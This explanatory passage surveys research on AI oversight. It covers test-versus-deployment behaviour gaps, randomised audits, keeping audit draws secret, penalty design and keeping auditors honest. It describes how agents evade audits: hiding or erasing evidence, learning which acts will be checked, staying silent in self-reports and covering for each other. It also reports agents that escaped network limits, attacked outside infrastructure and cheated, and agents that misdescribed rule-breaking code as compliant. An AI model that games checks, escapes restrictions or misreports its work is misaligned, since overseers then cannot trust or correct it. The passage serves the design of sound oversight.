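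Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. They studied how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right objective of the test and telling it a wrong one moved its results substantially in opposite directions. The gap was also largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly.

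The two results are compatible, because peralice's sentence disclosed both the test and what it measured. They suggest that recognising a test improves a model's record mainly when the model also knows what counts as passing. The agent in Kovařík and colleagues' model always knows this. A real model may guess wrongly and get a worse record than its behaviour in use would justify.

### Making tests more like real use

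If models behave differently because they recognise tests, a developer can try to remove the clues they rely on. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI do this by building tests from real conversations. They take conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They then count how often the replies contain each kind of misbehaviour.

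The method removes most of the clues, at least in ordinary chat. The Decoder reports that when researchers asked a model whether it was in a test, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of standard safety tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similarly low share of replayed ones. This brings the developer closer to the second row of the table, where tests can both catch and restrain a misaligned agent.

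When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replays correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4 the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst error was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, so a test record can mislead badly even when the model isn't adapting to tests.

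Rare violations remain a problem. Williams and colleagues aimed to detect only new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in at least about 3 in 100,000 replies. A violation just below that rate would still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion replies. The replays are also harder to make realistic when a model uses tools whose results depend on the outside world, as in the tasks where Mythos 5 went wrong.

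In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes removing details of specific tests and oversight methods from models' training text, but admits that the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. Filtering might make tests harder to recognise, but it would be less effective against an agent that complies until it is certain it is in real use, because the agent can become certain from the real task itself.

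For this kind of agent, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) propose in *Plan B for Alignment* to make real use look more like a test. In the example with 1,000 tests, this would help if the agent were then certain in fewer than 1 in 1,001 uses that it was not being tested. It would have to risk violating on tasks that might be tests, so further tests would again reduce its violations.

The July incident and similar but separate incidents at Anthropic are reasons for caution about this idea. Anthropic reviewed its own incidents and found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. Doubt about what is real might restrain an agent that is waiting to be sure, but it could make a reckless agent more dangerous by giving it another reason to think its targets don't exist. Random checks after release would give the waiting agent a reason to comply without making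 real people look simulated.

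## How audits of AI systems should be randomised

An overseer that keeps checking an AI system after release can seldom check everything the system does. It has to decide which acts to examine, how often, who should examine them and how heavily to penalise violations. The research on these choices is mostly from 2026 and consists largely of theory and experiments on small models.

### Which side should be unpredictable

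An overseer who checks only some of an agent's acts should choose them unpredictably, because an agent that knows which acts will go unchecked can save its violations for those. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a design for long-lived personal assistants, therefore assigns audits at random, on the grounds that "predictable audits are equivalent to no audit for a gaming agent". That is too strong as a general rule, since a company that reviews every bank transfer its agent makes loses nothing by announcing it. If the company reviews only a tenth of the transfers, it needs to stop the agent from predicting which ones. The agent's own unpredictability doesn't help the overseer in this way, and in the case of Bob's robot both sides lost the deal because of it.

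*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) starts from Becker's argument that heavy penalties allow rare checks. People and firms have limited wealth, which caps the penalty, but the developer of an AI system writes the training objective and can make its penalties as large as it likes. In the worked inspection game, the agent gained 2 from an uncaught violation and lost 8 from a caught one, a difference of 10, so an audit probability of 20% was enough to deter it. If the difference were 1,000, a probability of 0.2% would be enough.

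Gans and Holden prove that rare random audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions. Evidence of a violation survives the agent's attempts to hide it, the agent cannot learn the result of the random draw before it acts, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward.

To see why the evidence matters, suppose the agent in the worked example can spend 1 on concealment, which cuts the chance that an audit detects its violation from 100% to 10%. At an audit probability of 10%, the agent does better by violating openly, which brings it 1 on average and gets it caught 10% of the time. If the overseer doubles the audit probability to 20%, the agent no longer gains from violating openly, but a concealed violation still brings it 0.8 on average and gets it caught only 2% of the time. An overseer who judged the new policy by how often it caught the agent might conclude that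 the agent had reformed, when it was violating as often as before.

At this penalty, the overseer would have to audit every act to deter the agent. A larger penalty still works, since a 1% audit probability is enough if getting caught makes a difference of 1,000. But if the agent can completely erase the evidence at a loss of 1, it gains 1 from every violation, whatever the audit probability and the penalty. The overseer then has to prevent erasure, increase the agent's loss from it, or reduce the agent's gain from violations, for example by giving it credit for stopping.

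The case for rare audits is even weaker if the agent can learn in advance which acts will be checked. Suppose it can give up 0.5 of payoff to learn whether the overseer will check a given act, and then violates only when there will be no check. It is never penalised, so the size of the penalty is irrelevant. Its average gain is 2(1 − p) − 0.5, which is positive whenever the audit probability p is below 75%. Leaks most undermine rare audits with severe penalties, because these rely almost entirely on the penalty to deter violations.

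### Keeping the draw secret

Secrecy also matters to an overseer who only wants to measure the violation rate. If it audits a random 20% of an agent's acts and counts each violation it finds as five, the estimate will be right on average for any agent, however cunning, as long as the agent's choices don't depend on the draw. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, calculate the error when they do. If the audit probability is ε, and the agent violates with probability μ₁ when there is an audit and μ₀ when there isn't, the estimate falls short of the true rate by

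(1 − ε)(μ₀ − μ₁)

In a simulation of 500 tasks with audits on 20% of them, Zhu and colleagues told an artificial agent whether each task had been drawn for audit. The agent attempted violations on 79.2% of tasks, but the overseer estimated the violation rate at 0.0%.

More audits don't solve this problem. If the overseer audited half the tasks, the same agent would break the rules on the other half, and the estimated violation rate would still be zero. The larger sample would also make the overseer more confident in the wrong figure.

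The simulated agent is a worst case. When Zhu and colleagues tested a real but fairly weak model, GPT-4.1 mini, it exploited a visible audit notice only when the text it was reading contained a planted instruction to do so. Even then, its violation rate differed by only 7.5 percentage points between audited and unaudited tasks. Nobody has shown that a model would exploit such a leak without being instructed to.

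The simplest protection is to wait until the agent has acted before randomly selecting what to audit, so that nothing it learns about the selection can change what it did. This works well for emails, code and reports that an overseer can examine later. But it cannot prevent violations, so for irreversible actions the overseer may need to check beforehand, in a way the agent cannot detect.

A developer could also train its model on an auditor's questions if it knew them in advance. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an evaluation designed to prevent this. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused safety prompts inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer system, which kept the institute's prompts and Google's model weights confidential. Overseers can also hide from the model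 which tasks are tests. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses this as a way to expose misaligned agents and to discipline them.

### Frequent or severe

In Becker's theory, an overseer can audit less often without weakening deterrence by raising the fine in proportion. A 2% chance of an audit with a fine of 50 and a 20% chance with a fine of 5 both give a violator an expected fine of 1, but the rarer audits are cheaper to run. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this substitution works on a language model in training.

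Developers often train a model against a reward model, which scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. The model being trained can learn to raise its score without giving better answers, and Wang and colleagues call the unearned part of the score rent. One of their reward models gave higher scores to confident detail but did not check facts. In at least 97% of probes, models trained against it invented details about studies, companies and laws that did not exist.

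The audit experiment trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 600 steps. Two larger reward models, which stood in for true quality, scored each audited answer, and the answer received a penalty proportional to any rent above a tolerated level. Other language models then judged how often the trained model's answers were better than those it gave before this training.

| Audits during training | Fine rate | Share of comparisons won |
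|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| Random, 2% of answers | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random, 5% of answers | 20 | about 71% |
| Random, 20% of answers | 5 | 71.4% |
| Random, 5% of answers, true score only | 0 | 68.0% |
| Targeted, 8.2% of answers | 20 | 73.1% |

At a fixed expected fine, each tenfold increase in the audit probability raised the win rate by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare audits with large fines cut the share of the model's score gain that was rent from 41% to 20%, but the judges hardly preferred the resulting answers to those produced without audits. Most of the improvement seems to come between audit probabilities of 2% and 5%, although three training runs per condition are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

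Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how the model learns. It wrote 512 answers at each step, so audits at 2% reached only about ten of them, and any fines were so large that a few fined answers could dominate the update. Frequent audits also help by providing more true-quality scores for training. At 5%, those scores alone raised the win rate by 1.4 points, compared with about 4 points when the fine was added, so the fine probably accounted for most of the gain at that rate. The researchers did not run the same check at 20%, where true scores are four times as common.

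This is compatible with Gans and Holden's result because the two agents respond to penalties differently. Gans and Holden's agent understands the audit lottery and can be deterred by a penalty it has never suffered, whereas Wang and colleagues' model learned only from the fines it received. A developer who imposes penalties during training should therefore prefer frequent, mild ones. Severe, rare penalties suit an agent that can reason about a penalty it has been told of and believes it will be imposed, and even then only if the draw stays secret.

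### Random or targeted

The last row of the table shows the results when Wang and colleagues audited suspicious answers instead of random ones. They audited an answer if its score from the reward model used in training exceeded its score from a reward model of a different family by more than a set amount.

Targeting gave the highest win rate of any partial audit, but its advantage over random audits at 5% was 2.3 percentage points (interval −1.0 to 5.3), which may be due to chance. Targeting also used more audits than planned, because the threshold was set to select 5% of answers and the share rose to 8.2% as the two reward models disagreed more during training. Per thousand audits, targeted and random auditing raised the win rate by about the same amount.

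An agent can also avoid audits by staying just below a fixed threshold. Economists look for this behaviour in tax data, where declared incomes bunch just under the point at which a higher rate begins. Wang and colleagues found 3.7% more answers than expected just below their audit threshold, compared with 0.1% under random audits, which have no threshold. The interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, which includes zero, so this is only weak evidence of bunching. The number of audits did not fall, so the model clearly had not learned to escape targeted audits in general.

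An overseer can combine the two methods by choosing audits at random but making some acts more likely to be audited than others. Research on security games shows how to set these probabilities. In these games, a defender with limited resources commits to a probability of protecting each target, and an attacker who knows the probabilities picks a target. The US Federal Air Marshals, the US Coast Guard and the police at Los Angeles airport have used such games to help schedule patrols. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using them to oversee AI.

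Suppose a company has one reviewer for an AI system that does medical work and coding. An undetected violation causes harm of 6 in medicine and 2 in coding, the violator gains as much as the company loses, and a check prevents the violation. If the reviewer always checks medicine, the violator turns to coding and causes harm of 2. If the reviewer splits the time evenly, the violator chooses medicine and causes an average harm of 3. The best policy is to check medicine with probability 3/4 and coding with probability 1/4. The expected harm is then 1.5 in either field, and the violator gains nothing by knowing the odds.

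Kim and colleagues would use such odds at several stages. During training, an overseer could recheck a random selection of the human ratings that a model learns from, weighted towards the most influential, because corrupting as little as 1–5% of the ratings can noticeably change the model's behaviour. Before and after release, the overseer could divide reviewers among fields such as medicine, law and coding. A company with several models could also use the method to decide which one handles each task. The models themselves need not have motives, because the opponent in most of these cases is a dishonest rater or a malicious user. It can also be nature, which stands for the worst failure that might happen.

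No experiments have tested the proposal yet, and the calculation is only as accurate as its payoff estimates. Airport security staff have a short list of terminals to protect and a fair idea of the harm an attack on each would do, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in an open-ended range of ways, some of which appear only when several models interact. Kim and colleagues count learning the payoffs among the main unsolved problems. An overseer with poor estimates can at least give every kind of act some chance of being checked, so that an error in those estimates doesn't make one risk-free for the agent.

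### Fixed dates or random ones

When an overseer wants current information more than deterrence, regular audits can be better than random ones. Suppose a company can run one audit every ten days on average and wants to notice when an update has changed its system's behaviour. With an audit every tenth day, its latest result is 4.5 days old on average. If it instead audits each day with a probability of 10%, the average age is 9 days, because random draws sometimes leave long gaps.

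Whether an audit needs a random date to deter violations depends on how much work it covers. If an audit held every ten days covers only that day's work, an agent that knows the date can commit violations on the other nine days. If the auditor reads a complete log of the past ten days that the agent cannot alter, the agent has no safe day even when it knows the date. Checks of a single day's work therefore need random timing, while reviews of a secure log can follow a fixed schedule. A company that is unsure whether its logs are secure could keep the fixed schedule and add random checks between the dates.

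### Whether an agent's reports should steer its audits

An overseer might save effort by asking the agent what it did and checking the parts that sound important. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* how this rewards an agent for saying less.

In one example, a model predicts which of two candidates a manager will hire. One is a punctual 28-year-old White man with three years' experience. The other is a 35-year-old Black woman with five years' experience who turns up five minutes late. The manager needs someone punctual and well qualified. The model picks the man and then rates how much each of five factors influenced its answer. An auditor can check a rating by changing only that factor and seeing how often the answer changes.

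| Factor | Model's rating | Actual influence |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates' identity | 0.1 | 0 |
| Lateness | 0.7 | 0 |
| Job requirements | 0.9 | 1 |
| Experience | 0 | 0 |
| Wording of the question | 0.3 | 1 |

For each factor the auditor checks, the model loses the square of the difference between its rating and the result. Suppose the auditor can make two checks and sets each factor's chance of being checked in proportion to its rating. The ratings add up to 2, so each factor's chance equals its rating. On average, the model loses 0.7 × 0.7², or 0.343, for lateness and 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.147, for the wording. The two smaller errors bring its expected loss to 0.5.

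In this example, a truthful report would lose nothing, but neither would a report that rated every factor at zero, because the auditor would have no reason to check any of them.

When the influences are less clear-cut, the model does better by reporting nothing. Suppose the job requirements and the wording each change the answer half the time, and the auditor tests each factor three times. Even an honest rating of 0.5 will differ from the test result, because three tests can't split evenly. The average loss is 0.083 per check, or 0.167 for the two factors, while reporting nothing still incurs no loss. Giving the model a bonus for each factor it reports creates the opposite problem. In the hiring example, the model would do best to claim an influence of about 0.39 for identity and experience, neither of which mattered.

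Zhang and colleagues suggest reserving part of the budget for checks chosen without regard to the report. If the auditor spreads 10% of its two checks evenly over the five factors, each factor has at least a 4% chance of being checked. In the original example, a silent model then loses 0.08 on average and an honest one still loses nothing.

In a simulation using 4,000 cases from four question sets, an agent always chose the best-paying report. When checks depended on the report, the agent rated 36.9% of factors at zero to avoid scrutiny. It reported every factor truthfully when checks ignored the report, and about 98% of factors truthfully with a 10% reserve. The reserve does not have to increase the total number of checks.

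The 10% figure won't suit every task. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, when two of the five factors each change the answer half the time, the auditor would have to reserve more than 45% of its budget before honesty became a better strategy than silence. To keep the reserve at 10%, it would have to test each factor at least 23 times instead of three. The small reserve probably did so well in the simulation because most factors changed the answer either nearly always or almost never.

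Five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families followed the same incentives when given the expected payoff of each possible report. They nearly always stayed silent when checks depended on the report and reported honestly when checks did not. This mainly shows that the models can find the largest number in a list. When given only a description of the audit rule, they adapted much less, though over repeated rounds with feedback they did hide more when checks depended on their reports. So current models mostly do not work out this incentive for themselves, but training that rewarded the reports with the highest payoff could teach it to them.

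A simpler reason for overseers not to rely on agents' reports is that many are false. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) studied AI agents that cheat on programming tasks and found that 22% of their reports described rule-breaking code as compliant. An auditor who examined only the work that agents flagged as doubtful would have missed these cases.

### Who keeps the auditor honest

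Using a random-number generator to select acts for audit can keep the temptation to save effort out of the selection. But somebody still has to examine the selected acts, and an auditor who rarely finds anything has little reason to look carefully. The inspector's problem therefore recurs between the auditor and the employer who monitors the auditor's work.

Agarwal and colleagues analyse a game between a solver and an auditor that may check its answers. Suppose the auditor gains 10 for catching a bad answer and loses 1 for each check. If it has no other losses, checking is worthwhile only when more than 10% of answers are bad, and in the mixed equilibrium exactly 10% are. An auditor rewarded only for catches therefore has no reason to check unless some answers are bad.

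The equilibrium is unstable because each model learns from the other's recent behaviour. When more than 10% of answers are bad, training pushes the auditor to check more. The solver then learns to give good answers, the checks stop finding bad ones, and training pushes the auditor to check less, so the solver gains from bad answers again. This cycle can continue without settling. A developer who looked while the solver was giving good answers might think the problem was solved, just as oversight was weakening.

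Agarwal and colleagues used a controller to interrupt the cycle by choosing among eight sets of rewards during training. In their main experiment, the solver either wrote code for a programming problem or declined, and the auditor either wrote a test to expose a bug or let the code pass. With the controller, the share of problems on which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. With two fixed sets of rewards, it ended at about 60%, and training the solver alone left it at 62.2%.

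On 400 problems from a different collection, the adaptive solver submitted wrong code 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% for one of the solvers with fixed rewards. This was partly because it declined much more often, and it also solved fewer problems. Each result comes from a single training run. The experiment shows that changing the rewards can keep an auditor useful during training, but the solver's caution did not suit the new problems.

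Another way to keep an auditor alert is to plant violations for it to find. In the example above, if just over 10% of the answers were deliberate fakes, the auditor would gain from checking even if the solver never misbehaved. The employer could also measure how many fakes the auditor missed, because it would know how many there were. This only works if the auditor cannot tell the fakes from real violations, and developers have the same difficulty making tests look like real use.

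Adding auditors helps less than it might seem because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, each may leave the work to the others, or one false alarm may set off more. They suggest rewarding complaints that contribute to a correct verdict and penalising needless ones. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, also study having agents score one another, and find conditions under which asking each agent what it believes about the others can discipline them all. Such schemes fail if the agents cover for one another, as Duclaux and colleagues' programs did when they could read each other's code.

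### Penalties that matter to the agent

Even a well-hidden audit that finds every violation will not deter an agent that has nothing to lose. In July 2026, in an incident separate from the UK AI Security Institute's, agents taking OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to exploit particular weaknesses and submit the answer strings they found. Gans and Holden report that many already had the answers by unauthorised means. They kept attacking other systems to defeat a check they expected on how they had obtained the answers, although OpenAI's grader made no such check.

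Expecting an audit therefore did change these agents' behaviour, but largely for the worse. By Gans and Holden's account, the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it, so that condition held. The conditions on the size of the penalty and the secrecy of the draw failed.

Most of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Suppose an agent can't reach an honest solution, stopping earns 0 points, and cheating earns 1 point if nobody notices and 0 if the grader disqualifies the agent. Cheating then never scores worse than stopping, whatever the audit probability. If stopping earned 0.3 points, an audit probability of 70% would deter cheating. Adding a penalty of 9 points for getting caught would lower that to 7%. Agents that thought they had already been disqualified had even less reason to stop, so an overseer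 needs a further penalty for agents that carry on after a first violation.

The grader was also fixed in advance, so the agents could gain by learning about it. If the overseer had chosen at random among several graders after the agents had finished, they could have discovered much less about how they would be graded.

Gans and Holden warn that a stated penalty may not change which actions an agent prefers. During training, a penalty works by changing the model directly. After release, the overseer can shut the system down, retrain it or take away its permissions, but these measures deter only an agent that would rather avoid them. None of them would deter an agent that expects to escape the overseer's control after one successful violation. An AI agent may also give up nothing by concealing a violation, since it may be using the developer's computing power to do so.

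Agents must also believe that audits happen. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the same incident, notes that agents who watched others attack for days without consequence would come to expect less risk, so the possibility of detection would deter them less and less. This suggests that overseers should let agents see that violations get caught. For tests, *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) instead recommends that monitors keep their findings from the agent so that it doesn't adjust its behaviour to them. The findings then do nothing to correct the agent, so other controls have to be ready to stop it. An overseer whose aim is deterrence can publish the result of each audit once the act is over, provided that the result doesn't help the agent predict the next audit.
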